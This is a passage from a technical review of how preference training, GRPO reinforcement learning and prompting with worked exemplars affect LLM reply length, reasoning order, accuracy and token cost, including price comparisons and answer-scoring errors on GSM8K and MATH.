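Singhal and colleagues tried several corrections. When they penalized length, training failed on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD the penalty cut the average reply from 94 tokens to 72, but the shorter replies won only 44% of comparisons against the uncorrected model. Balancing the preference data so that longer and shorter replies won equally often worked much better on Stack. Replies there fell from 257 tokens to 148, well below their length before preference training, and still won 57% of comparisons against the uncorrected model. On WebGPT, the same correction left the reward model barely better than chance at predicting preferences.

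Later recipes correct for length from the start. Tülu 3 trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model, and divided each reply's score by its length because this version performed better. Preference training raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a measure that adjusts for reply length, from 12.4% to 33.5% for the model with 8 billion parameters and from 26.3% to 49.6% for the one with 70 billion. Preference training therefore still improved replies a good deal after length was largely accounted for, which the WebGPT result alone would not have suggested.

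DeepSeek's developers matched the lengths of preferred and rejected replies in the 66,000 pairs used to train R1's helpfulness reward model. They scored only the final reply for helpfulness, not the reasoning before it, so helpfulness preferences influence how R1 presents its answer but don't directly affect how long it reasons.

### Long replies and reasoning before the answer

The length of a reply and the order of its reasoning and answer need separate explanations. A preference for length rewards a reply that gives the answer first and explains it afterwards just as much as an equally long one that ends with the answer. But the model can use its intermediate results to reach the answer only if it writes them first.

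ChatGPT's behaviour in 2023 shows that long replies don't always include useful reasoning. GPT-3.5's early replies about prime numbers were wordy, but the reasoning came too late to help. ChatGPT's last-letter replies were terse, but it should have padded them too if a general preference for length were behind its worked solutions.

Preference training could still favour reasoning indirectly. Human judges presumably prefer correct answers, and a model that reasons first gets more answers right, so a good reward model would also reward reasoning before answering. Tülu 3's smallest model improved from 76.2% to 84.3% on GSM8K during preference training. But the test prompt contained eight exemplars with reasoning, so the model was already reasoning before it answered, and the gain must have come from better reasoning or better answer formatting. The experiments by Singhal and colleagues don't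 test this effect, because they used open questions and conversations, which rarely have a short final answer whose position could be checked.

### Growing reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Developers can reward correctness directly when a question has a known answer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, this way, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base without instruction tuning. The model wrote 16 replies to each question and received rewards for correct answers and for following the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its replies grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

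R1-Zero's template described an assistant that reasons before answering, and the format reward required the reasoning to appear between special markers, so the model did not discover this step on its own. It did learn to reason for longer, check its work, and try other approaches.

Some of the growth depended on the length limit the developers set. After 8,200 steps, they doubled the maximum from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. *DeepSeek-R1* also suggests that PPO, a widely used alternative algorithm, may keep replies shorter because it penalises each token for departing from an earlier version of the model, and these penalties add up as a reply gets longer.

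### How length normalisation favours long wrong answers

Liu and colleagues argue that R1-Zero's training algorithm could itself have lengthened replies. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each reply with others to the same question. If reply i earns a reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the replies in the group. Training makes the tokens of a reply more probable when its advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative. In the form that Liu and colleagues analysed, the algorithm maximises the average over questions of

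(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min[ rᵢₜAᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ]

Here G is the number of replies in the group and |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in reply i. The ratio rᵢₜ is the probability of token t under the updated model divided by its probability before the update, and clipping removes the benefit of moving that ratio too far from 1. The bias comes from the factor 1/|oᵢ|, which divides a reply's advantage among its tokens.

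In a group with two correct replies (reward 1) and two wrong ones (reward 0), the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If one wrong reply has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, dividing by length gives each token −0.01 in the short reply and −0.001 in the long one. Training therefore discourages each token of the long wrong reply a tenth as strongly. Among correct replies, it encourages the tokens of short ones more strongly.

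Over many updates, this should make wrong replies longer and correct ones shorter. Which effect dominates depends on the questions. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) notes that on hard training questions, where most replies are wrong, training favors longer replies overall until the model gets most of them right.

Experiments support this. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect replies than when it used only correct ones. *R²PO* (2026) measured replies to 100 GSM8K questions before and after 100 steps of GRPO. Correct replies stayed at 212 tokens on average, while incorrect ones grew from 281 to 295. The change and the sample are both small, but the change is in the predicted direction and came early in training.

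Liu and colleagues removed both divisions, by length and by standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters on MATH questions, using the original GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Replies grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. They kept growing under the original GRPO after the reward began to level off, but Dr. GRPO limited this later growth. It also made wrong answers on the tests much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. The bias therefore explains only part of the growth. Five popular open-source implementations of PPO also divided by reply length, so many attempts to reproduce R1-Zero probably had the same bias. By November 2026, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, presented Dr. GRPO as a standard fix.

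It is unclear how much the bias affected R1-Zero. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each reply as a whole and does not divide by its length, while the version that Liu and colleagues analysed comes from an earlier DeepSeek paper. If the printed formula matches the code, R1-Zero's replies grew for other reasons.

Reinforcement learning does not always lengthen replies. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes an instruction-tuned model trained this way on questions about images. Its replies became much shorter early in training and stayed short, although its accuracy improved.

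### When reasoning earns no reward

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues showed in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (February 2026) that training can also remove the habit. They designed a reward for answers that no program can check, such as proofs or essays. The model writes a chain of thought, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it then gives a reference answer. Reasoning earns a higher reward if it makes the reference answer more likely.

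The experiments started from two aligned models with 3 billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. They used four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR contain maths problems with short answers that a program can check. NuminaProof, which contains mathematical proofs, and Alpaca, which contains general instructions, have long reference answers. The table shows the average chain-of-thought length in tokens.

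| Training data | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 327 | 299 | 222 | 381 |
| DeepScaleR | 355 | 437 | 218 | 533 |
| NuminaProof | 474 | 9 | 226 | 5 |
| Alpaca | 134 | 14 | 84 | 17 |

These counts include about five tokens of formatting, so the models had almost stopped writing out reasoning on proofs. At that point, they predicted the reference answers about as well as models trained to answer without reasoning.

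On the checkable problems, chains of thought got shorter at first and then recovered their length. Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the initial drop to the starting models, which tended to give the reference answer a lower probability after a longer chain of thought, so early training favoured shorter ones. Reasoning later improved accuracy on MATH and DeepScaleR, where the trained models got between 32% and 57% of questions right, compared with between 10% and 18% for models trained to answer immediately. Reasoning never helped on proofs and general instructions. One possible reason is that a proof already consists of written reasoning, so a separate chain of thought adds little. Kwiatkowski and colleagues similarly suggest that a long answer gives a model enough tokens to do the necessary computation while writing it.

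Penalising short reasoning or keeping the model close to its starting point prevented the collapse, but the results got worse. More training might have changed the outcome. An earlier study trained models for roughly ten times as long with a related reward, and they eventually did better with reasoning than without it, even on long answers.

The same experiments also trained both models with an ordinary reward for correct answers, and the effect on reasoning length differed between them. On MATH, Qwen's reasoning doubled from 222 to 452 tokens as its accuracy rose from 21% to 56%. Llama's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, but its reasoning stayed at about 320 tokens. On DeepScaleR, Llama's reasoning became shorter while its accuracy nearly tripled. Longer reasoning is therefore one way to earn more reward, but whether training produces it depends on the model and the task. Both models already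 wrote out reasoning before this training began, so these results show what keeps the habit going or ends it, but not how it started.

### Comparisons between base and aligned versions

The ideal study would test one model on the same bare questions after pretraining and after every later training stage. Each of the studies above covers part of this.

| Study | Versions | What the researchers measured | What they left out |
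|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhou | Mistral-7B and PaLM-2 Large, base and instruction-tuned | Accuracy on plain questions | Reply length |
| Liu and colleagues | Six base models | Whether replies answered the question | Aligned versions of the same models |
| Singhal and colleagues | Llama-7B before and after preference training | Reply length and reward | The base model, and questions with a short final answer |
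| *Tulu 3* | The same model after each stage of later training | Accuracy, mostly with exemplars in the prompt | Reply length on bare questions |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | DeepSeek-V3-Base during reinforcement learning | Reply length and accuracy | Prompts that don't ask for reasoning |
| Kwiatkowski and colleagues | Two aligned models before and after further training | Length of reasoning and accuracy | The base models |

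None of them reports how often a base model and its aligned version reason before answering a bare question, or how long that reasoning is. Tülu 3 would suit such a study because its developers released the instruction data and a checkpoint from the end of each training stage. Researchers could give every version GSM8K questions without exemplars and record where the answer first appears in each reply. They could also repeat the instruction tuning with the 334,252 maths solutions cut down to their final answers. If the resulting model still worked through its arithmetic without being asked, imitation of worked maths solutions could not be the main cause.

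## A 2025 measurement of output length and accuracy under four kinds of prompt

In *Incorporating Token Usage into Prompting Strategy Evaluation*, Sypherd, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured how much three aligned models write when they receive only a question, which the training studies did not do. They also tested zero-shot CoT, answer-only few-shot and few-shot CoT prompts. Few-shot CoT produced shorter replies than zero-shot CoT for every model on every test, and higher accuracy in eight cases out of nine.

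The main purpose of the 2025 measurement was to show that prompts which score slightly better can use many more tokens. This required full token counts, which papers on prompting often leave out.

### How they counted

The study tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion and 32 billion. Each model answered 6,511 questions from BBH, 1,319 from GSM8K and 1,531 from MMLU. The few-shot prompts contained three exemplars for BBH, eight for GSM8K and four for MMLU. Sypherd and colleagues left out commercial models because of the expense. They estimated that running all their prompts on GPT-4o would have cost about $680 at January 2025 prices.

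The 2025 study estimated token counts by dividing the number of characters by four. This puts all three models on the same scale, but it probably undercounts tokens in arithmetic. The string "25*3=75" has seven characters, so it counts as 1.75 tokens, but a real model's tokenizer would split it into about five.

The length averages exclude empty replies and replies more than four standard deviations from the mean, such as those where a model got stuck in a loop. For the Qwen models, this removed less than 1% of replies under every prompt. Llama produced empty or looping replies more often, and the exclusions removed 8.6% of its replies on BBH with answer-only exemplars.

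Each result comes from a single run. The standard errors are about half a point on BBH and one point on the other two tests, so a difference of a point or two on GSM8K or MMLU may be due to chance. When a separate experiment repeated six of the GSM8K settings, accuracy changed by 0.1 to 1.3 points.

The table shows average output tokens, with accuracy in brackets.

| Test set | Model | Question-only | Zero-shot CoT | Answer-only few-shot | Few-shot CoT |
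|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Llama 8B | 221 (51.1%) | 351 (63.2%) | 226 (35.4%) | 335 (70.5%) |
| BBH | Qwen 14B | 197 (63.5%) | 254 (79.7%) | 143 (62.0%) | 195 (81.2%) |
| BBH | Qwen 32B | 201 (63.4%) | 242 (82.3%) | 144 (71.2%) | 182 (87.2%) |
| GSM8K | Llama 8B | 162 (77.3%) | 203 (75.5%) | 147 (79.3%) | 145 (83.4%) |
| GSM8K | Qwen 14B | 180 (81.2%) | 194 (81.9%) | 150 (83.5%) | 125 (87.6%) |
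| GSM8K | Qwen 32B | 197 (83.4%) | 199 (84.1%) | 192 (85.2%) | 135 (89.4%) |
| MMLU | Llama 8B | 201 (51.1%) | 342 (69.4%) | 208 (58.8%) | 182 (65.7%) |
| MMLU | Qwen 14B | 162 (76.4%) | 347 (81.4%) | 130 (78.4%) | 163 (81.8%) |
| MMLU | Qwen 32B | 249 (65.3%) | 357 (84.5%) | 194 (77.3%) | 186 (85.2%) |

### What the question alone produces

On GSM8K, adding "Let's think step by step" hardly changed how much the Qwen models wrote. Qwen 32B averaged 197 tokens without the instruction and 199 with it, and Qwen 14B went from 180 to 194. Llama's replies grew by a quarter, but its accuracy did not improve. None of the three changes in accuracy (−1.8 to +0.7 points) is clearly more than chance. In 2023, Chen and colleagues also found no effect on ChatGPT's GSM8K score, but without token counts they could not explain it. The 2025 counts suggest that aligned models already write about as much working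 on such problems without the instruction as with it.

Most of that text must have come before the answer. A model with 8 billion parameters would be very unlikely to solve 77% of these problems if it stated the answer before explaining it.

On MMLU, by contrast, the instruction lengthened Qwen 32B's replies from 249 to 357 tokens and raised its accuracy from 65.3% to 84.5%. Llama's accuracy rose by 18 points and Qwen 14B's by 5. On BBH, the three models gained between 12 and 19 points. As with ChatGPT, the instruction was redundant for grade-school arithmetic but useful for many other questions.

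The extra length does not explain the size of these gains. On MMLU, Qwen 14B's replies grew the most, by 185 tokens, but its accuracy rose the least. On BBH, Qwen 32B wrote only 41 more tokens with the instruction, but its accuracy rose by 19 points.

The position of the answer may matter more. In a sample MMLU prompt that Sypherd and colleagues published, "Answer: Let's think step by step." comes after the question and its four options. The question-only prompts for MMLU were about seven tokens shorter, roughly the length of "Let's think step by step.", so they probably ended with "Answer:". A model may respond to that cue by naming an option before it reasons, so the reasoning comes too late to improve the answer.

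That would fit an odd result for Qwen 32B. Given only the MMLU questions, it wrote 50% more than Qwen 14B and scored 11 points lower. Sypherd and colleagues offer another explanation, that larger models use extra tokens better but have trouble outperforming smaller ones when given less context. The grading program may also have marked some of Qwen 32B's correct answers wrong, an error they acknowledge it could make.

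They describe explaining before answering as the default behaviour of aligned models, but they did not check whether the reasoning came before the answer. They released every prompt and reply, so someone else could check. They ran no base models, so they could not test whether alignment causes this behaviour. That causal claim would be hard to support with Qwen2.5 anyway, because the base versions that Liu and colleagues tested already answered every question.

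### Shorter replies with worked exemplars

Few-shot CoT shortened replies by 5% to 25% on BBH, 29% to 36% on GSM8K and 47% to 53% on MMLU, compared with zero-shot CoT. Average accuracy rose by 4.6 points on BBH and 6.3 on GSM8K, and fell by 0.9 on MMLU. Six of the eight individual gains are probably real, and the other two, for the Qwen models on MMLU, are smaller than one point.

Replies to prompts with worked exemplars were also shorter than replies to the question alone in seven of nine cases, and accuracy was higher in all nine. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen 32B used about a third fewer tokens with exemplars and scored six points higher. Liu and colleagues had found that exemplars lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-Math base models, so the aligned versions seem to use them differently, although the two studies also used different tests and exemplars.

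The input token counts show roughly how closely the models imitated the exemplars' length. Eight GSM8K exemplars added 529 tokens to the Qwen models' prompts, or about 66 tokens each for question, reasoning and answer together. The Qwen models' replies averaged 125 and 135 tokens. The replies moved towards the exemplars' length but stayed well above it, perhaps partly because many test questions needed more steps.

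Sypherd and colleagues interpret the higher scores as evidence that correct reasoning in the prompt makes a model's own reasoning more correct, even when it also makes that reasoning shorter. Their experiment can't separate this explanation from the possibility that the exemplars made the answers easier to grade. They deliberately gave no formatting instructions, so only the exemplars showed the models how to format an answer.

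### Llama's lower score on MMLU

The only clear loss was Llama's on MMLU, where accuracy fell from 69.4% with the instruction to 65.7% with worked exemplars. The difference is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance, though across nine comparisons it would not be very surprising for chance alone to produce one difference this large.

Sypherd and colleagues looked into the poor result on MMLU and found that its exemplars, which came with their testing software, contained much shorter reasoning than the exemplars for the other two tests. They suspected that this had limited accuracy. The early experiment by Wei and colleagues gives the idea some support, since LaMDA's GSM8K score fell when an annotator condensed the reasoning in the exemplars.

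The token counts support the suspicion for BBH but not for GSM8K. Adding reasoning lengthened each MMLU exemplar by about 70 tokens and each BBH exemplar by about 150, though these are estimates because the answer-only exemplars may have used different questions. A whole GSM8K exemplar, including its question, averaged 66 tokens, so its reasoning was shorter still. Yet GSM8K showed the largest average gain of the three tests, so absolute length alone can't explain why MMLU was the exception.

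Seventy tokens may still be too few for the kind of reasoning that helps on MMLU. In the sample reply from Sypherd and colleagues, Qwen 14B answers a question about why psychoanalysts ask patients about their dreams. It goes through the four options, explains why three belong to other schools of psychology, and picks the fourth. An exemplar with 70 tokens of reasoning has little room for such a comparison, so a model that imitates it might check fewer options.

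The Qwen models complicate this explanation because their MMLU replies also shrank by about half, but their accuracy did not fall. A smaller model may depend more on writing out the comparison, but one model on one test is weak evidence for that. Sypherd and colleagues note that other researchers have improved accuracy with deliberately concise reasoning, and they leave the discrepancy for future work.

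Llama recovered the lost accuracy with self-consistency, which samples several replies to a few-shot CoT prompt and takes the most common answer. With ten samples, it reached 69.5%, 0.1 points higher than with the step-by-step instruction alone, but used about 22 times as many tokens.

### Exemplars without reasoning

Answer-only exemplars show replies of a few tokens, such as "(A)" for a multiple-choice question. They made replies shorter than the question alone did in seven of nine cases, which Sypherd and colleagues attribute to the models matching the pattern. If so, the aligned models matched it only loosely, since they still wrote between 130 and 226 tokens on average. The researchers' theoretical model of token use assumes that a model shown bare answers will give a bare answer, which would be far shorter.

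An average of 150 tokens could mean that most replies were about that long, or that half had five tokens and the rest nearly 300. On GSM8K, the models' accuracy suggests the former. They solved between 79% and 85% of the problems with answer-only exemplars, slightly more than with the question alone, and would probably have done much worse if they had given half of their answers without any working. The far larger PaLM scored much lower with exemplars of this kind in 2022, apparently because it followed the pattern and skipped the reasoning, whereas aligned models seem to keep reasoning despite the exemplars.

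Worked exemplars produced shorter replies than answer-only exemplars in five cases out of nine, including all three on GSM8K. Qwen 32B averaged 192 tokens after seeing bare answers and 135 after seeing worked solutions, possibly because bare answers don't show the model how to reason briefly, so if it reasons anyway, it does so in its usual style. Some of the difference in reply length may also come from the choice of questions. The two sets of GSM8K exemplars must have contained different questions, because they added almost the same number of input tokens, 517 and 529. With the same questions, the reasoning would have made the worked set much longer.

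The effect of answer-only exemplars on BBH depended on the model. Llama's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 35.4% and Qwen 14B's fell by 1.5 points, while Qwen 32B's rose by nearly 8. Llama's replies stayed the same length on average, but Sypherd and colleagues excluded empty and runaway replies from that average. Even if every excluded reply had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, these replies would explain at most 9 of the 16 points Llama lost. The rest could come from replies that open with an answer, as the exemplars do, and add the reasoning too late to improve it, or from answers that the grading program failed to find.

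### Token Cost

To compare prompts by efficiency, Sypherd and colleagues introduced a measure called Token Cost. The average version divides all the tokens a prompt uses, input and output together, by the accuracy it achieves:

average Token Cost = tokens / accuracy in percentage points

On GSM8K, Qwen 14B used 281 tokens per question and scored 81.2% when given only the question, so its average Token Cost was about 3.5 tokens per percentage point of accuracy. With worked exemplars, it used 759 tokens per question and scored 87.6%, for an average of about 8.7.

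The marginal version measures what each additional point costs when someone moves from one prompt to another that uses more tokens:

marginal Token Cost = (tokens₂ − tokens₁) / (accuracy₂ − accuracy₁)

For the same two prompts, this ratio is 478 / 6.4, or about 75 tokens per extra point of accuracy. Averaged over all models and tests, moving from the question alone to few-shot CoT took 65.3 tokens per extra point, and moving from few-shot CoT to self-consistency with ten samples took 6,701.8.

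The two averages do differ, but the second is unstable. The values behind it range from about 1,300 tokens per point for Llama on GSM8K, where self-consistency added 5.6 points, to about 17,000 for Qwen 32B on the same test, where it added 0.4. When the gain is that small, ordinary noise in the score changes the result by thousands of tokens.

Sypherd and colleagues point out a different weakness in the average version. On a multiple-choice test with four equally common answers, a prompt that told the model to output "(B)" every time would score 25% using about four tokens. Its average Token Cost would be 0.16, far better than that of any real prompt they tested. A low value is therefore little evidence of a good prompt unless the accuracy is also acceptable.

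They also developed a formula to predict how token use grows with the number of exemplars and samples. It predicted that few-shot CoT would use five times as many tokens as the question alone, because the prompts had five exemplars on average. The models actually used three times as many. Long default replies help explain the shortfall, since the question-only prompts already used 281 to 412 tokens in total and the exemplars reduced some of the output.

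For anyone paying by the token, the main problem with Token Cost is that it counts input and output tokens equally. With Qwen 14B, the Token Cost of a GSM8K question is about two and a half times as high with worked exemplars as with the step-by-step instruction. The difference in price is much smaller, because the exemplars lengthen the input but shorten the output, and input tokens are cheaper.

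### From none to eight exemplars

Sypherd and colleagues also varied the number of GSM8K exemplars from zero to eight. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the nine settings.

| Exemplars | Llama 8B, with reasoning | Qwen 14B, with reasoning | Qwen 32B, with reasoning | Llama 8B, answer-only | Qwen 14B, answer-only | Qwen 32B, answer-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.5 | 81.2 | 83.2 | 77.6 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
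| 1 | 82.2 | 84.5 | 84.3 | 77.0 | 83.2 | 85.5 |
| 3 | 82.5 | 88.8 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 84.2 | 85.1 |
| 5 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 87.3 | 78.0 | 83.5 | 84.8 |
| 8 | 82.4 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 79.2 | 83.9 | 84.9 |

Llama got nearly all of its gain from a single exemplar with reasoning, and Qwen 14B levelled off at three. Only Qwen 32B improved further, by 1.8 points between three and eight exemplars. Answer-only exemplars made little difference at any number, and most of the changes are about as large as the standard error.

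When the exemplars included reasoning, the marginal Token Cost was 30.5 tokens per point for the first three exemplars and 553.8 for the next five. For answer-only exemplars, the figures were 117.2 and 1,621.5. The last figure is based on an average gain of only 0.2 points, so it shows little more than that the benefit had roughly stopped.

The shortening also seems to have happened within the first three exemplars. If the eight worked exemplars were about equally long, the first three added some 200 input tokens. Qwen 14B's total token use rose by only 137, so its replies must have become about 60 tokens shorter. The next five exemplars raised the total by almost exactly their own length, so the replies had stopped shrinking. Qwen 32B followed the same pattern, and its replies were about 50 tokens shorter by the third exemplar. Llama's replies barely changed. An aligned model apparently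 needs only a few examples to pick up a more concise style.

Accuracy also levelled off in other tests, and sometimes declined. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), accuracy on algebraic tasks stabilised at around 10 exemplars and in most cases fell beyond 50. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) tested several chat models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on sorting software requirements into categories. Some of them did worse with too many examples, even though the examples were relevant. The best number of examples differed between models, as it did among the three tested on GSM8K.

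### When exemplars pay for themselves

If exemplars add ΔI input tokens to a question and save ΔO output tokens, they reduce its cost when

output price / input price > ΔI / ΔO

On GSM8K, moving from the step-by-step instruction to eight worked exemplars raised Qwen 14B's input from 104 to 633 tokens and cut its output from 194 to 125. The exemplars therefore added 529 input tokens and saved 69 output tokens, so they save money only if an output token costs more than 7.7 times as much as an input token. On MMLU, four exemplars added 796 input tokens and saved 184, and the break-even ratio is 4.3. The same calculation for all nine cases gives these ratios:

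| Test set | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 43.6 | 11.7 | 11.5 |
| GSM8K | 9.1 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| MMLU | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.7 |

When Sypherd and colleagues collected prices in January 2025, output cost four times as much as input for GPT-4o and five times as much for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At a ratio of four, exemplars would not have saved money in any of the nine cases.

Charging five times as much for output as for input has since become common. In late 2026 this ratio applied to the newest models in OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list, every model in Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide, and the Gemini 4 models sold by Google Cloud. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page lists output at only three times the price of input. The table gives prices per million tokens, and its last column shows the price of input that the company has recently processed and stored, as a share of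 the normal input price.

| Model | Input | Output | Output ÷ input | Stored input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | 5 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | 5 | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $15.00 | 5 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $2.50 | 8.3 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, off-peak | $0.22 | $0.66 | 3 | 3% |

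At the price of GPT-6.2 Sol, and with Qwen 14B's token counts, a million GSM8K questions would cost $2,148 with the step-by-step instruction:

104 × $2 + 194 × $10 = $2,148

With eight exemplars, they would cost $2,516:

633 × $2 + 125 × $10 = $2,516

The exemplars raise the cost by 17% and accuracy by 5.7 points. On MMLU, at the same prices, the cost is $3,808 with the instruction and $3,560 with exemplars, a saving of about 7% with no measurable change in accuracy.

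Using fewer exemplars would help more on GSM8K. By the estimate above, three exemplars added about 200 input tokens and saved Qwen 14B about 60 output tokens compared with the bare question, so they break even when an output token costs a little over three times as much as an input token. At current prices, they would cut the total cost by about a tenth and still raise accuracy by nearly eight points.

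Prompt caching changes the calculation much more. The exemplars are the same for every question, so a company can process them once and reuse the stored results for every prompt that begins with the same text. If reading stored input costs 5% of the normal price, the break-even ratio for Qwen 14B on GSM8K drops from 7.7 to about 0.4, and exemplars save money in all nine cases at every price in the table. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices, a million GSM8K questions with eight stored exemplars would cost about $1,511, 30% less than with the step-by-step instruction.

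Short sets of exemplars may be too short to be stored. Anthropic's minimum is 512 tokens for its newest models and 1,024 to 4,096 for older ones. The GSM8K set has about 529 tokens, but that count is estimated from characters, so the set might fall below even the lowest minimum. OpenAI requires 1,024 tokens for its recent models, more than any of the three sets contains.

OpenAI suggests that customers whose prompts fall slightly short of the 1,024-token minimum for caching consider adding useful examples to reach it. Using sixteen exemplars instead of eight would bring the GSM8K set to about that length. Storing text for 30 minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, but with GPT-6.2 Sol, the longer set would be cheaper than the shorter one by the third question. Accuracy on GSM8K, however, had mostly levelled off well before eight exemplars.

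The savings also depend on steady traffic. By default, Anthropic keeps stored text for only five minutes after its last use, so someone who asks one question an hour would pay to store the exemplars each time and never benefit. A benchmark run suits caching because it sends thousands of questions in quick succession, as long as the researchers don't draw new exemplars for each question. On MMLU, the sample prompt names the subject before the question, so each of the 57 subjects would need its own stored text.

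All these calculations combine the reply lengths of older models with the prices of newer ones. Current flagship models are also reasoning models, and Google Cloud charges for their thinking at the output price. Sypherd and colleagues excluded such models, so we can't tell from their counts how much exemplars would save with reasoning models.

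## Whether exemplars improve the reasoning or only make answers easier to score

Sypherd and colleagues found higher accuracy with worked exemplars, but on GSM8K easier scoring could explain the whole gain. In two other studies that dealt with scoring errors directly, most recent models did at least as well with an instruction to reason as with ordinary worked exemplars, though some older or very small models still benefited from the exemplars. Neither study covered BBH, so the gain there remains unexplained. Scoring errors don't affect token counts, so exemplars shorten replies whichever explanation is right.

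### Reading the last number instead of the box

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues traced much of the apparent benefit of exemplars to the way common test software extracts answers. OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, two open-source packages, take the last number in a reply as the answer to a GSM8K question. Without exemplars, models often put the answer inside \boxed{} and then keep writing, so the software can pick up a later number and mark a correct answer wrong.

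Suppose a question asks how many rolls a bakery has left after it bakes 4 trays of 12 and sells 30. The table shows how two invented replies end.

| Prompt | End of the reply | Last number | Number in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CoT | The bakery has \boxed{18} rolls left out of the 48 it baked. | 48 (wrong) | 18 (right) |
| Few-shot CoT | 48 − 30 = 18. So the answer is \boxed{18}. | 18 (right) | 18 (right) |

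Both replies solve the problem, but only the second gets credit under the last-number rule. The exemplars in this study ended with "So the answer is" and a boxed number, so a model that copied them ended its reply with the number the program was meant to extract. Cheng and colleagues also report a real case in which a model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the program extracted 12.

Other scoring rules fail in similar ways. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a scoring program for a multilingual set of grade-school maths problems that treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. Twelve thousand, written "12.000" in a German reply, would count as 12. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared pattern-matching rules with a language model's verdicts and found that the rules substantially understated the accuracy of many models. Some models lost marks even when they followed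 the required format, often because their answers were too wordy to match the reference answer.

### GSM8K and MATH with corrected scoring

Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the number inside \boxed{}. They tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every prompt, with or without exemplars, told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in \boxed{}, so their zero-shot prompt specified an answer format, unlike the prompts in the token study.

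When the scoring program took the last number in a response as the answer, few-shot prompts consistently beat the zero-shot prompt on GSM8K. The zero-shot prompt beat all the few-shot prompts once the program read the boxed answer instead, but that comparison was uneven because Cheng and colleagues had corrected only the zero-shot scores.

They then applied the correction to every prompt and chose exemplars in seven different ways, including at random, by similarity to the test question, and by the number of reasoning steps. With eight exemplars, accuracy was usually no higher than zero-shot on either GSM8K or MATH. They also varied the number of exemplars for two Qwen models. Choosing exemplars with many steps sometimes made few-shot prompting more accurate than zero-shot on GSM8K, but only by about 0.2 percentage points (two or three questions). On MATH, almost every few-shot setting was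 less accurate than zero-shot.

Llama 3.1 8B scored about 86% on GSM8K both with and without exemplars, but it missed some different questions. It missed 91 questions under both prompts, 92 only without exemplars and 91 only with them. The exemplars therefore changed the result on 183 questions, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to incidental effects of changing the prompt. That is plausible, but the totals don't rule out that exemplars helped with some kinds of problem and hurt with others.

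### Masked and scrambled exemplars

To find out which part of an exemplar mattered, Cheng and colleagues replaced more and more of it with "xxx":

1. They masked the question.
2. They also masked the reasoning, leaving only the closing phrase "So the answer is" with its answer.
3. They masked the closing phrase too.

Accuracy on GSM8K fell at each step, and with everything masked it returned to the uncorrected zero-shot level. The closing phrase alone preserved some of the benefit, which is good evidence that exemplars help the scoring program find the answer. Accuracy also fell when the reasoning disappeared, and Cheng and colleagues attribute this to format as well. The test can't confirm that because it used the old last-number rule, so the drop could mean either that the program had more trouble reading the models' answers or that fewer answers were correct.

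They investigated the reasoning further by damaging the worked answers and leaving the questions intact. They replaced half the tokens with "XXX" in one version, shuffled the words in another, and replaced every word in a third. Accuracy did not fall significantly in most settings. With half the tokens replaced, Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did slightly better than with clean exemplars.

These models evidently did not need readable reasoning in their exemplars. But each damaged exemplar still contained the instruction to reason step by step and box the answer, so the result is little evidence about prompts like those of Sypherd and colleagues, where only the exemplars show the format.

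### Solutions written by stronger models

The usual exemplars might be too easy to teach a recent model anything. Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, using solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model than the ones being tested. R1's solutions were so long that the researchers used at most four. In one, about two people assembling a jigsaw puzzle, R1 rereads the question to check its interpretation of one person's speed.

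The new exemplars generally produced better results than the usual eight, but overall they brought little or no improvement over zero-shot prompting. They occasionally beat it, for example when Qwen2.5-72B received six Qwen2.5-Max solutions on MATH. The models did not learn to check their own work from R1's examples.

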